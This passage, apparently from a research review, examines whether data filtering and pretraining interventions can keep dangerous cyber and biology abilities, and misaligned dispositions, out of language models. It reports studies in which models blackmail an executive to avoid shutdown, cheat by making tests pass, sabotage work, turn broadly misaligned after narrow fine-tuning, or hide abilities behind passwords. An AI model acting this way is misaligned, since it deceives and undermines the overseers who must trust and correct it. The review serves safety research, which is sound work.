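Data filtering, gradient routing and suppression all require a developer to pick out the text that teaches an unwanted ability. In most of the experiments, that text covered a subject such as medicine or viral proteins, and models could lose the subject without losing much else. This may not work for abilities that depend on skills models also need for ordinary tasks. The argument has four premises:

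1. A harmful task requires both specialised knowledge and general skills, such as programming, planning and recovering from mistakes.
2. Many wanted tasks require the same general skills.
3. If a model has the knowledge but lacks the skills, training that brings the skills forward also brings the harmful task forward.
4. Removing the knowledge prevents the harmful task only if the model can't infer it, look it up or get it from a user.

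Suppose a model gains the necessary skills at compute C_S and the necessary knowledge at compute C_K. If it needs both and nothing else, the harmful ability appears at the larger of the two:

C_u = max(C_S, C_K)

Filtering raises C_K, and better training lowers C_S. Here are two hypothetical abilities that both appear at 10²⁵ FLOP but respond differently to these changes:

| Compute (FLOP) | Ability limited by skill | Ability limited by knowledge |
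|---|---|---|
| C_S | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ |
| C_K | 10²² | 10²⁵ |
| C_u after a filter raises C_K a hundredfold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
| C_u after better training lowers C_S tenfold | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ |

The same filter delays one ability a hundredfold and does not affect the other. Better training in general skills brings forward only the skill-limited ability. In practice the two quantities are not independent. A more skilled model may work out facts that nobody taught it, so C_K can fall as skills improve.

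### How Claude Mythos Preview learned to write exploits

Cyber attack looks like an ability limited by skill. An attacker has to find a vulnerability (a flaw in a program) and then write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to do something the program's owner wouldn't allow). In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

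Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to exploit software flaws. They describe this ability as "a downstream consequence" of the model's general progress in programming, reasoning and working independently. The same progress also made the model better at patching flaws.

One of the flaws it found shows how ordinary the necessary knowledge can be. For 27 years, OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had a bug in the code that tracks which pieces of a message have arrived. The code checked only one end of a range of numbers, and it compared numbers in a way that gave wrong answers when they were very far apart. Together, these mistakes let an outsider crash the machine. Anyone who writes network software needs to understand both kinds of mistake, so a developer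 could hardly remove that knowledge from a model and still have a good programming assistant.

Mythos Preview was much better at exploiting software flaws than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. They also ran each model on about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and graded the worst crash it caused from 1 to 5, where 5 means complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached level 1 or 2 roughly 250 to 275 times and level 3 once. Mythos Preview reached level 1 or 2 in 595 cases and level 5 in ten.

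The number of basic crashes little more than doubled, while cases of complete control rose from zero to ten. Steady improvement in the models at each step would produce this pattern if a full exploit required every step to succeed.

A month before the announcement, Anthropic had described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The model had therefore passed C_w for some defensive work without reaching C_u for writing exploits. The gap between the two thresholds was small enough that Anthropic had a model past both within about a month.

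The UK's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos Preview and found it more capable than earlier models. When the testers directed it to attack and gave it network access, it could carry out multi-stage attacks. These tests confirm the ability but not Anthropic's explanation of where it came from. Carlini and colleagues don't report a comparison with a model trained without security material, and a model can learn about exploits from its general training data without being explicitly trained on them. Their account is good evidence that a developer can produce this ability without aiming for it, but weaker evidence that filtering would have made no difference.

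### What OpenAI has disclosed about Astra

OpenAI grades its models under its Preparedness Framework, in which Critical is the highest level of dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that an upcoming model, Astra, had advanced significantly in both coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model to do so. Neither announcement explains whether OpenAI trained Astra for cybersecurity.

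OpenAI's other descriptions of its training are general. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions varied data, filtering to reduce personal information, and reinforcement learning to improve reasoning. These statements are consistent with the ability being either a by-product of general training or the result of a deliberate effort.

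OpenAI had trained an earlier model for part of the task. *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes that coding model as the first the company had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities". The model scored 77.6 per cent on a set of security puzzles, up from 67.4 for its predecessor. But the score on a test of general command-line work also rose, from 64.0 to 77.3 per cent, so the gain on security puzzles could have come from better general skills, the direct training or both. The direct training also shows that a company may regard finding flaws as a wanted ability, since software owners have to find flaws before they can fix them.

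Astra's results provide some evidence that specialised knowledge matters in cybersecurity too. In one test, OpenAI gave the model a description of a known browser flaw and the patch for it. Astra failed to exploit that flaw, but it recalled a different one from its training and used it to sketch an approach that worked. Filtering accounts of past flaws out of the training data might have prevented this.

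Such a filter would probably not have removed the whole ability. OpenAI built another test from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. During the test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. It could not have memorised those flaws, though it may have learned general techniques from documents about older ones.

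### Why biology may be easier to separate

Dangerous work with pathogens depends more on specialised facts, many of them in scientific papers that developers can identify. O'Brien and colleagues built their filter from a collection of such papers. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can also limit dangerous abilities that are closely intertwined with useful ones. Their example is offensive hacking, which is intertwined with defensive cybersecurity.

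If cyber attack depends mainly on general skills and pathogen biology on specialised knowledge, a model with better general skills should improve more at the first. The results that OpenAI published for Astra and its predecessor partly fit this prediction:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws in real products (out of 226) | 34 | 86 |
| Reverse-engineering programs, up to four attempts (per cent) | 68.7 | 99.2 |
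| Reproducing biological AI models from papers (per cent of published performance) | 69 | 83 |
| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble (rank correlation) | 0.529 | 0.528 |
| Predicting how mutations affect a human protein (R²) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Questions on human pathogens (per cent) | 66.5 | 65.9 |

Astra improved greatly on both cyber tests, while its results on virus shells and human pathogens barely changed. Its clearest gain in biology was in reproducing AI models, which is mostly programming. Even within biology, therefore, computational work may be limited by general skill and other work by specialised knowledge.

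The tests use different scales, so the sizes of the gains can't be compared directly. The flat results also have other possible explanations. Noise in laboratory measurements limits how well any model can predict them. Some companies, including OpenAI, have also mentioned filtering harmful material from pretraining data, which could have held some scores down.

Another test weakens the contrast. OpenAI asked scientists to write down laboratory procedures that they had used and that were not available online, then insert a mistake for the model to diagnose. Astra answered 48 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with an 80th percentile score of 36 per cent among 12 experts. A model can therefore use what it has learned elsewhere to solve practical biology problems that no document describes exactly. But Astra had presumably learned a lot of ordinary biology, so the result doesn't show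 that a filtered model could do the same.

The two fields also differ in how a model can get missing information. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to search for a flaw, it read the code, guessed where the problem might be, ran the program and revised its guess. A standard tool can confirm many kinds of memory error automatically, so the model can test its guesses without a person to judge them. It can find the one fact it needs, the location of the flaw, by experimenting on the program.

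A language model can't carry out a pathogen experiment alone, because the experiment takes a laboratory, materials and time. Filtering out the result of such an experiment may therefore leave a gap that is expensive to fill, whereas a model trained without descriptions of known software flaws can still look for new ones. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards may also be easier to apply to software flaws than to pathogens, because it needs answers that a program can check.

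### Inferring what a filter removed

A model may also recover withheld knowledge by combining harmless facts. Casper and colleagues cite several studies that suggest language models have a surprising ability to do this. In one of these studies, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although no training example had said so, and correctly answer other questions about it.

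The model did this without writing out any reasoning, so it must have made the inference during training or while computing the answer. Treutlein and colleagues also found that the ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models learning complicated patterns. This suggests that a filter could work on a small model and fail on a larger one, even if both memorise facts equally well. But locating a city from distances is much simpler than reconstructing a dangerous laboratory method, because many of the method's details may not follow from anything in the text left after filtering.

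Maiwald and colleagues' protein models are a larger test of the same concern, although they predict sequences rather than state facts. Larger models were better at predicting viral mutations even when trained without viral proteins, so some of what they learned from other proteins evidently applied to viruses. But most of the unfiltered models' gain depended on the viral data, which supports the view that a lack of specialised knowledge can still limit what a model can do.

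Repetition makes inference harder to prevent. Suppose a model could deduce a hazardous fact from three separate clues, each in ten documents, and a filter independently misses 2 per cent of the relevant documents. The chance that at least one copy of every clue survives is:

(1 − 0.98¹⁰)³ ≈ 0.6 per cent

If each clue appears in 100 documents, the chance rises to about 65 per cent. A surviving clue may still be too rare for the model to learn. But a filter would not flag a clue that looks harmless on its own, so every copy would survive. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge in practice from data that has passed a filter.

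Even perfect removal would not close the other routes described in the fourth premise, because a filtered model can still use hazardous information that a user or a search tool adds to its prompt.

### Whether harmful and general ability rise together

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of language models on safety tests and a single measure of general capability. The more capable models tended to have more of the hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests. We would expect this if wanted and unwanted abilities depend on the same skills, but also if larger models simply learned more about every subject in their training data.

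A correlation between wanted and unwanted abilities across models trained in the usual way shows how the two relate when nobody tries to separate them. O'Brien and colleagues tried to separate them with a strong filter, which greatly reduced hazardous knowledge with little loss of general ability. So for hazardous knowledge, the correlation is not inevitable.

A more useful measure is how far a model's score on a test of harmful ability falls below the trend for ordinary models with the same general score. If ordinary models with a general score of 60 usually score 50 on the harmful test, a model with the same general score that gets 30 is 20 points below the trend. A successful method should produce a large gap without reducing the general score. The test has to measure the harmful task itself, because a model that has lost facts about hacking might still be able to find a flaw by reading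 the code.

This limits what we can conclude from the small losses measured after filtering. GRAM could switch off cybersecurity with little loss elsewhere, but Roland and colleagues measured how well their small models predicted text on the subject, not whether they could break into computer systems. The small losses in medicine and biology likewise came from removing facts, while the shared-skill argument predicts large losses from removing a skill. Losses in neighbouring sciences did grow when Shilov and colleagues' strict biology filter also removed articles on those sciences. Programming is the subject closest to hacking, and it is among the abilities developers most want to improve.

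Anthropic has tried to separate wanted abilities from unwanted ones in a large commercial model. The Decoder reported that the company experimented with selectively reducing some cyber capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7. The model scored 80.6 per cent on a test of reasoning about documents, up from 57.1 for Opus 4.6. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a summary of the model's documentation, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that its general capabilities were ahead of Opus 4.6 but its cyber capabilities were similar.

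Opus 4.7 is the most direct sign that a developer can raise general ability at large scale while limiting cyber ability. But Anthropic would need to compare it with a version trained without the attempt to limit cyber ability before crediting the training method. Opus 4.7 was also well behind Mythos Preview in general ability, so it might not yet have reached the level at which cyber ability rises sharply. Similar scores could also come partly from the model refusing or holding back more often, which would be a change in disposition rather than capability.

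### What defenders and medical researchers would lose

A developer who could remove a model's ability to exploit software would have to decide whether removing it was worth the loss to defenders. OpenAI gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer fixing a product or from someone planning an attack. It acknowledges that restrictions meant to prevent harm have made legitimate security work harder.

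The same skills help defenders considerably. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Professional reviewers checked 198 of its reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 per cent. For 16 years, automated testing and human reviewers had missed one flaw in FFmpeg, which many services use to process video. After Astra broke into a browser and an operating system in tests, OpenAI had it write patches for the flaws it had used.

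Whether defenders gain more than attackers may depend on timing. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they did from fuzzers, tools that feed programs random input to find crashes. But they also warn of a difficult transition. When they wrote, software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential flaws the model had found, and an attacker with a similar model could use any of the rest. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and groups linked to states already use AI tools in cyber operations, so the danger could come from existing kinds of attacker.

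Anthropic responded by giving Mythos Preview first to a limited group of companies and open-source developers. This approach controls who has the ability instead of whether it exists, which makes sense when C_w and C_u are close together. Its value depends on how much software defenders can repair before others build a comparable model. It also excludes many defenders. Tse and colleagues note that open-weight models let security teams study flaws and respond to attacks on their own computers, without relying on a few companies. Weakening the cyber abilities of open models would remove some of that benefit, although attackers can download the same models.

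Keeping an ability in the model but restricting access to it has drawbacks too. OpenAI says Astra's safeguards may slow or stop legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. The company can adjust such safeguards after release, but it would have to train the model further to restore an ability it had kept out during training.

In medicine, fewer people would be affected, but some would lose a tool for important work. Several of the abilities that OpenAI tests as warning signs are useful in research. Predicting whether an altered virus shell will assemble could reduce trial and error in designing viruses that carry therapeutic genes into a patient's cells. Predicting which animals' cells a coronavirus can enter could help researchers decide which experiments to do first.

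Most people who use a general assistant never need specialised virology, and the scientists who do often work for institutions that a company can check. A company could therefore leave it out of its general model and give those scientists access to a separate module or database. This approach would be much harder to apply to cyber attack, because a company can't limit programming to a small group of vetted users without giving up much of what its customers pay for.

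## Unwanted dispositions as opposed to unwanted knowledge

Few people have a good reason to want a model that deceives or insults its users, so removing these dispositions would sacrifice much less than removing a dual-use skill. But filtering the training data is a poor way to remove them. A model that has never read how to grow a particular pathogen would have to work out the method, and might fail. Insulting someone takes only ordinary words, and lying takes little beyond knowing the truth, so a model could still do both after its developer had deleted every insult and lie from the data.

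Filtering can even make a model's conduct worse, because the model may need to recognise bad conduct to avoid it. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models easily learned to refuse medical questions, probably because the medical words were unfamiliar. This may not carry over to deception, which has no distinctive vocabulary.

O'Brien and colleagues likewise expect filtering to work best against harms that require precise knowledge, and less well against toxic text. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, treats filtering as better suited to broad domains of knowledge than to narrow behaviours.

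### Toxic text that makes post-training easier

Developers have long filtered toxic text out of pretraining data. In 2023, Longpre and colleagues found that this made models worse at identifying toxicity and at answering questions in most subjects. But models trained on more toxic text also generate more of it.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that post-training changes this trade-off. A network represents many features of a text, such as its toxicity, as directions in its activations. When there are more features than dimensions, some of the directions have to overlap. The researchers define a feature's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other feature:

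entanglement of feature i = max |v_i · v_j|, over all j ≠ i

Here v_i is the unit vector in the direction of feature i. If toxicity has an entanglement of 0.8, pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity also shifts them by 0.8 units along some other feature, which the model may need for harmless text. In a toy transformer with 12 features and 4 dimensions, a rare feature became less entangled as the researchers added data on it.

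They then trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The 4chan share ranged from 0 to 25 per cent, bringing the total to between 20 and 26 billion tokens. Simple classifiers that read the activations of single attention heads identified toxic text about one percentage point more accurately, on average, for the model trained on the most 4chan text than for the model trained on none. The number of heads whose classifiers were highly accurate also rose, which matters more than the small average gain because the researchers' method of reducing toxicity adjusts only 30 heads while the model generates text.

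Without this steering, models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic, but with it, toxicity first fell and then rose as the share of 4chan text increased. Li and colleagues say that they have settled whether developers should filter toxic text, which is a lot to conclude from models this small. The benefit also depends on the steering being applied. Anyone who downloads the model can leave it out, and would then have a more toxic model than filtering would have produced.

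### Rewriting harmful text, and when to start

Another option is to keep the information in harmful text but change how the text presents it. Maini and colleagues did this in *Safety Pretraining* with models of 1.7 billion parameters. They had a language model rewrite harmful passages to explain why the behaviour was dangerous, and turned the most harmful ones into requests followed by refusals. They also scattered a special tag through harmful text so that the model being trained would learn to predict the tag when a text was becoming harmful.

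A text-generation method called SafeBeam uses the tag to make the model's output safer. The model works on ten candidate continuations at once and repeatedly drops the half most likely to lead to the tag. Maini and colleagues report that their methods cut the success rate of harmful requests from about 39 to about 8 per cent on standard safety tests.

They applied these changes from the start of pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a later start would work better. They trained models of the same size on 600 billion tokens and introduced the rewritten text, refusals and tags after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of the tokens. Until then, the models were trained only on safe text. A fourth model was trained only on safe text throughout, much as if a filter had removed everything harmful.

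| Measure | Best start (per cent of pretraining) |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers, ordinary generation | 20 or 60 |
| Harmful answers after fine-tuning on school mathematics, ordinary generation | About 20 |
| Harmful answers, SafeBeam | 0 |
| Resistance to optimised attack strings, ordinary generation | No clear difference |
| Resistance to optimised attack strings, SafeBeam | 20 or 60 |
| Willingness to answer harmless requests, ordinary generation | 0 or 20 |

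Before instruction tuning, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe of the four under ordinary generation. This is direct evidence that removing unsafe examples from the training data can make a model more likely to continue harmful text.

No start time is best on every measure because the measures depend on different things. SafeBeam relies on the model's estimate of how likely the tag is, and an early start gives the model longer to learn which texts carry it. Consistent with this, safe and harmful text were easiest to tell apart in the activations of models that had seen the tags from the beginning. For ordinary generation, Sam and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a model may need a stable grasp of language first in order to learn more than shallow rules about safety.

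Starting earlier also exposes a model to more of the altered text, so the experiment does not fully separate the effects of timing and amount. But safety did not rise steadily with the amount, so amount alone can't explain the results. The starting time had little effect on general ability, with average scores between 35.6 and 37.2 per cent.

### Documents about how AI systems behave

Pretraining data also contains a great deal of writing about AI, including novels and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. A model later trained to act as an AI assistant might take its idea of how assistants behave from this writing. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment.

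Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, ran the first controlled test. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training. One model had ordinary data. Another had data filtered by a list of keywords, which removed 9.3 per cent of pretraining documents, including most text about AI and much else. The other two had ordinary data plus generated news articles, research papers, lectures and stories, which made up about 1 per cent of all tokens. For one model, these documents described AI systems that behaved well in high-stakes situations, and for the other, systems that behaved badly.

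The researchers wrote 4,174 questions with the help of a Claude model to measure the models' dispositions. Each question describes a situation in which the AI has one aligned and one misaligned option. In one example, the AI is designing its successor and can make it adopt either the developers' goals or, secretly, the AI's own. The generated documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect carried over to new situations.

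| Misaligned choices (per cent) | Matched questions | Textbook questions | Matched questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Text about AI removed | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9 | 6 | 9 |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The result on the textbook questions shows that the model had not simply memorised the right answers.

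Post-training consisted of about 4 billion tokens of instruction tuning, then training on pairs of better and worse answers. The last column gives results with a prompt telling the model it is a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The model trained on good examples kept a lead of 25 points over the one trained on ordinary data, down from 36. Without that prompt, its rate of misaligned choices rose from 9 to 13 per cent during post-training. Tice and colleagues attribute the rise to their safety data, which mostly covers misuse by people rather than deception or power-seeking by AI.

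Surprisingly, after post-training, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AI made misaligned choices less often than the model trained on ordinary data. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that bad examples can make a disposition easier to correct. But the benefit appeared only when the documents were present throughout pretraining. When the researchers added them only during mid-training, or in a final billion tokens afterwards, the models made misaligned choices 42 and 43 per cent of the time after post-training, more than the ordinary-data model. Each condition had only one training run, so it is hard to know how much of this pattern is due to chance.

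Good examples, by contrast, also worked when added late. Adding half a billion tokens of them at the very end cut misaligned choices to 1 per cent before post-training and to 15 per cent after post-training, without the prompt. A developer could therefore apply the method to an existing model. Models given the good examples scored 2 to 4 points lower on average on seven tests of general ability.

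There are two reasons to be cautious about the drop from 45 to 9 per cent. First, the misaligned options are meant to be obvious, so a model could score well by learning which answer people expect. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose them less than 1 per cent of the time when told it was a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, and 99 per cent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. Second, the comparison model was weak. With the helpful, harmless and honest prompt, two open models of similar size, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, made misaligned choices only 8 and 13 per cent of the time after their own post-training, without these documents. Better post-training may therefore produce much the same result on this test.

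### Tests on larger models

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of Tice and colleagues' documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI and another on the same amount about badly behaved AI, and left a third unchanged. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training.

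On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller and all three did much better than the original models. On seven tests of conversation, the model behaved at least as well with either kind of document as the untouched copy did, and on most of them the kind made little difference. On one test, the documents about bad behaviour worked better. When the models had to carry out tasks, such as coding problems that they could pass only by cheating, average scores did not differ significantly.

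OpenAI's researchers suggest that the documents may help by making alignment a more prominent topic for the model, rather than through the specific scenarios in them. That would explain why good and bad examples had similar effects. The researchers also note that they tried only one kind of document and that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a fictional scenario in which an AI reading a company's email learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some Claude models blackmailed him. The researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should think and behave, and on stories about admirable AI characters. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the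 stories were not about blackmail.

They believe that the bad behaviour came from a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training consisted of conversations, so when Claude had to act on its own, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a similar scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

The advantage lasted through reinforcement learning. Differences in training may explain why this seems to contradict OpenAI's result. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems. Anthropic's documents explained the principles behind the behaviour, while OpenAI's showed an AI choosing between two actions.

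Another Anthropic experiment suggests that training on examples of good behaviour works better when they include the reasons for it. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant declined to misbehave in situations much like those in three tests. Average misbehaviour across the tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the assistant's answers also discussed the ethical reasons, it fell to 3 per cent.

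Three million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas reduced misbehaviour as much as 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the tests, and led to better behaviour on a broader assessment. Training on near-copies of a test can therefore hide a bad disposition without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations very different from the tests.

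*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence that such documents affect what a model learns later. Two models received identical alignment fine-tuning but adopted different values, depending on which description of intended behaviour they had trained on beforehand.

### Narrow training that causes broad misconduct

Bad dispositions can also spread from a small amount of fine-tuning data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a programming request with insecure code and did not warn the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

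The code alone did not cause this, because in a control experiment where the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the trained model did not become broadly misaligned. One explanation is that a malicious assistant would give someone insecure code without warning, so training on such examples strengthens a malicious character that the model had already learned to represent. A filter that looks for harmful statements would probably miss these examples, because each one looks like ordinary bad code.

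Tice and colleagues tested whether their documents about well-behaved AI would protect a model from this. They fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned. For example, a model fine-tuned on the sports advice suggested stealing cars and selling drugs when asked how to make money quickly. No kind of pretraining data consistently helped.

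Inoculation prompting builds on the same idea as the security-class control. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. Because the instruction accounts for the behaviour, the model is less likely to learn it as a general habit. Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When the training prompts told the model to speak Spanish, it learned to write in capitals but still answered in English when the instruction was absent.

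The method has also worked in a realistic setting. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks where it could cheat, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. The model learned to cheat and became more likely to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Inoculating the model by adding a line to the training prompt that presented cheating as acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still cheated almost every time during training. Developers also have to know which bad behaviour their training data teaches before they can write such a line.

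Good behaviour may spread in a similar way. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. Its behaviour improved on dozens of tests, including in areas the training had not covered, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure.

### What later training overturns

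A disposition is often a choice between actions that a model can already take, so a small amount of data may be enough to reverse it. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) measured how much data this takes in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They mid-trained their largest model, with 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about AI dispatchers who follow the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the fairest crew under the charter was also the cheapest.

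When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning but replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter, and the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. When asked, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a model's stated values are weak evidence of how it will act.

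The 2 per cent figure makes the result look more surprising than it is. The other 98 per cent of examples fitted both motives equally well, so every example that could distinguish between them favoured profit. Still, real post-training data could easily contain a few examples that reward the wrong motive while most fit either motive. The charter carried over only partly to rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated, with mid-training raising compliance from 19 to 53 per cent. The experiment covers one simple fictional task, usually with one run per condition.

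A disposition can survive a much larger amount of unrelated training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their finished models on 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, and the rates of misaligned choices hardly changed. Together with the charter experiment, this result suggests that the content of later training matters more than its length. A tendency learned from data can last in situations that later training doesn't cover, but later examples that favour a different choice easily reverse it.

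Reinforcement learning fits this pattern less well. Baines and colleagues also used it to train a 26-billion-parameter model on assignments where both motives led to the same choice. Mid-training on the charter had raised compliance by 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning, but after reinforcement learning without written reasoning it made a difference of only 8 points, and the model mostly chose the cheaper crew. Nothing in the rewards favoured profit over the charter, but comparing prices may have been the easiest way to earn them. If so, even rewards that seem neutral can bring back a disposition that earlier data had suppressed.

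## What evidence would show that an ability has been kept out

A low test score alone can't show that a developer has kept an ability out of a model, because further training can bring back an ability as well as a disposition. A model can also fail a test for several reasons, so a convincing case needs several kinds of evidence. One kind is a comparison with a model trained in the same way but on unfiltered data.

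| Evidence | What it rules out | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails a test | It does the task readily when asked in that way | It refuses, misreads the format or succeeds rarely |
| It still fails after strong elicitation | The prompts, tools and light training tried so far can draw the ability out | A better method would work |
| An unfiltered twin passes the same test | The test is too hard or the models are too small | The ability is hidden, not missing |
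| Recovery takes a lot of further training | The ability is only hidden | Someone can afford the training |
| The result holds across seeds and scales | It came from one lucky run or one model size | A still larger model would learn the ability |
| The model fails in realistic use, with tools and search | Users can easily supply what is missing | A better tool or source would supply it |

A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored lower than an otherwise identical unfiltered model and held up under long further training, but they could answer hard questions when the prompt included the relevant text. Maiwald and colleagues suspect a similar weakness in protein models that look up related sequences when they run.

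Comparing a model with its twin is informative only if the twin has the ability. A small model's twin may lack it, and training a twin of a frontier model would double the pretraining compute, so the evidence is hardest to get for frontier models, where it matters most.

### Failing every attempt

Suppose a model fails all n independent attempts at a task. The highest success rate p that is still plausible, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that would produce n failures in a row 5 per cent of the time:

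(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model fails a task in all 300 test attempts, its true success rate could still be about 1 per cent. At that rate, a million attempts by users would produce about 10,000 successes. Lowering that upper limit to one in a million would take about 3 million attempts without a success. These figures also hold only if the test attempts resemble real ones, and a determined user may write much better prompts than the testers did.

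Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare failures from much smaller tests. For each query, they measure the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, even if it gave a harmless one in the test. Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds. They assume that for large n it follows a power law:

−ln Q(n) = c × n^(−k), where c and k are positive constants

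For example, suppose one query in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, and one query in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 chance. The formula predicts that one query in 100,000 has at least a 1.7 per cent chance. A test with 1,000 queries would probably show no harmful answers, but someone who found that rare query could get a harmful answer by repeating it about 60 times.

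The researchers tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries was to produce a harmful output. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time, and too low 34 per cent of the time. In most of these tests, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword, not of useful instructions in general.

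This is a good way to estimate how often a safeguard will fail, but it doesn't show whether a model rarely gives harmful answers because it lacks the knowledge or because it usually refuses.

### Hidden abilities and missing ones

Developers need to remove the effect of refusals before drawing conclusions about capability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common methods. One is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, which answers requests without refusing. The other is to fine-tune a model on the dangerous task itself. A developer can use the same helpful-only model for many tests but has to fine-tune separately for each dangerous task.

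*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) examines how well fine-tuning finds an ability known to be there. The researchers trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover them without it. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough, even when they covered only a restricted set of tasks. Reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably. Casper and colleagues cite several studies, including Hofstätter and colleagues (2025), in which fine-tuning or other changes drew harmful abilities out of models that had seemed relatively safe.

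If a model still fails after training meant to draw out an ability, that is much better evidence that the ability is absent than failure after prompting alone. If it succeeds, the developer has to work out whether the training revealed an existing ability or taught a new one, and the two cases can look identical before training.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose to distinguish them by how much information the model takes in. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), compares the loss on each training example, just before the model learns from it, with the final model's average loss on new examples:

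EDL = Σ_i (loss on example i before training on it − final test loss)

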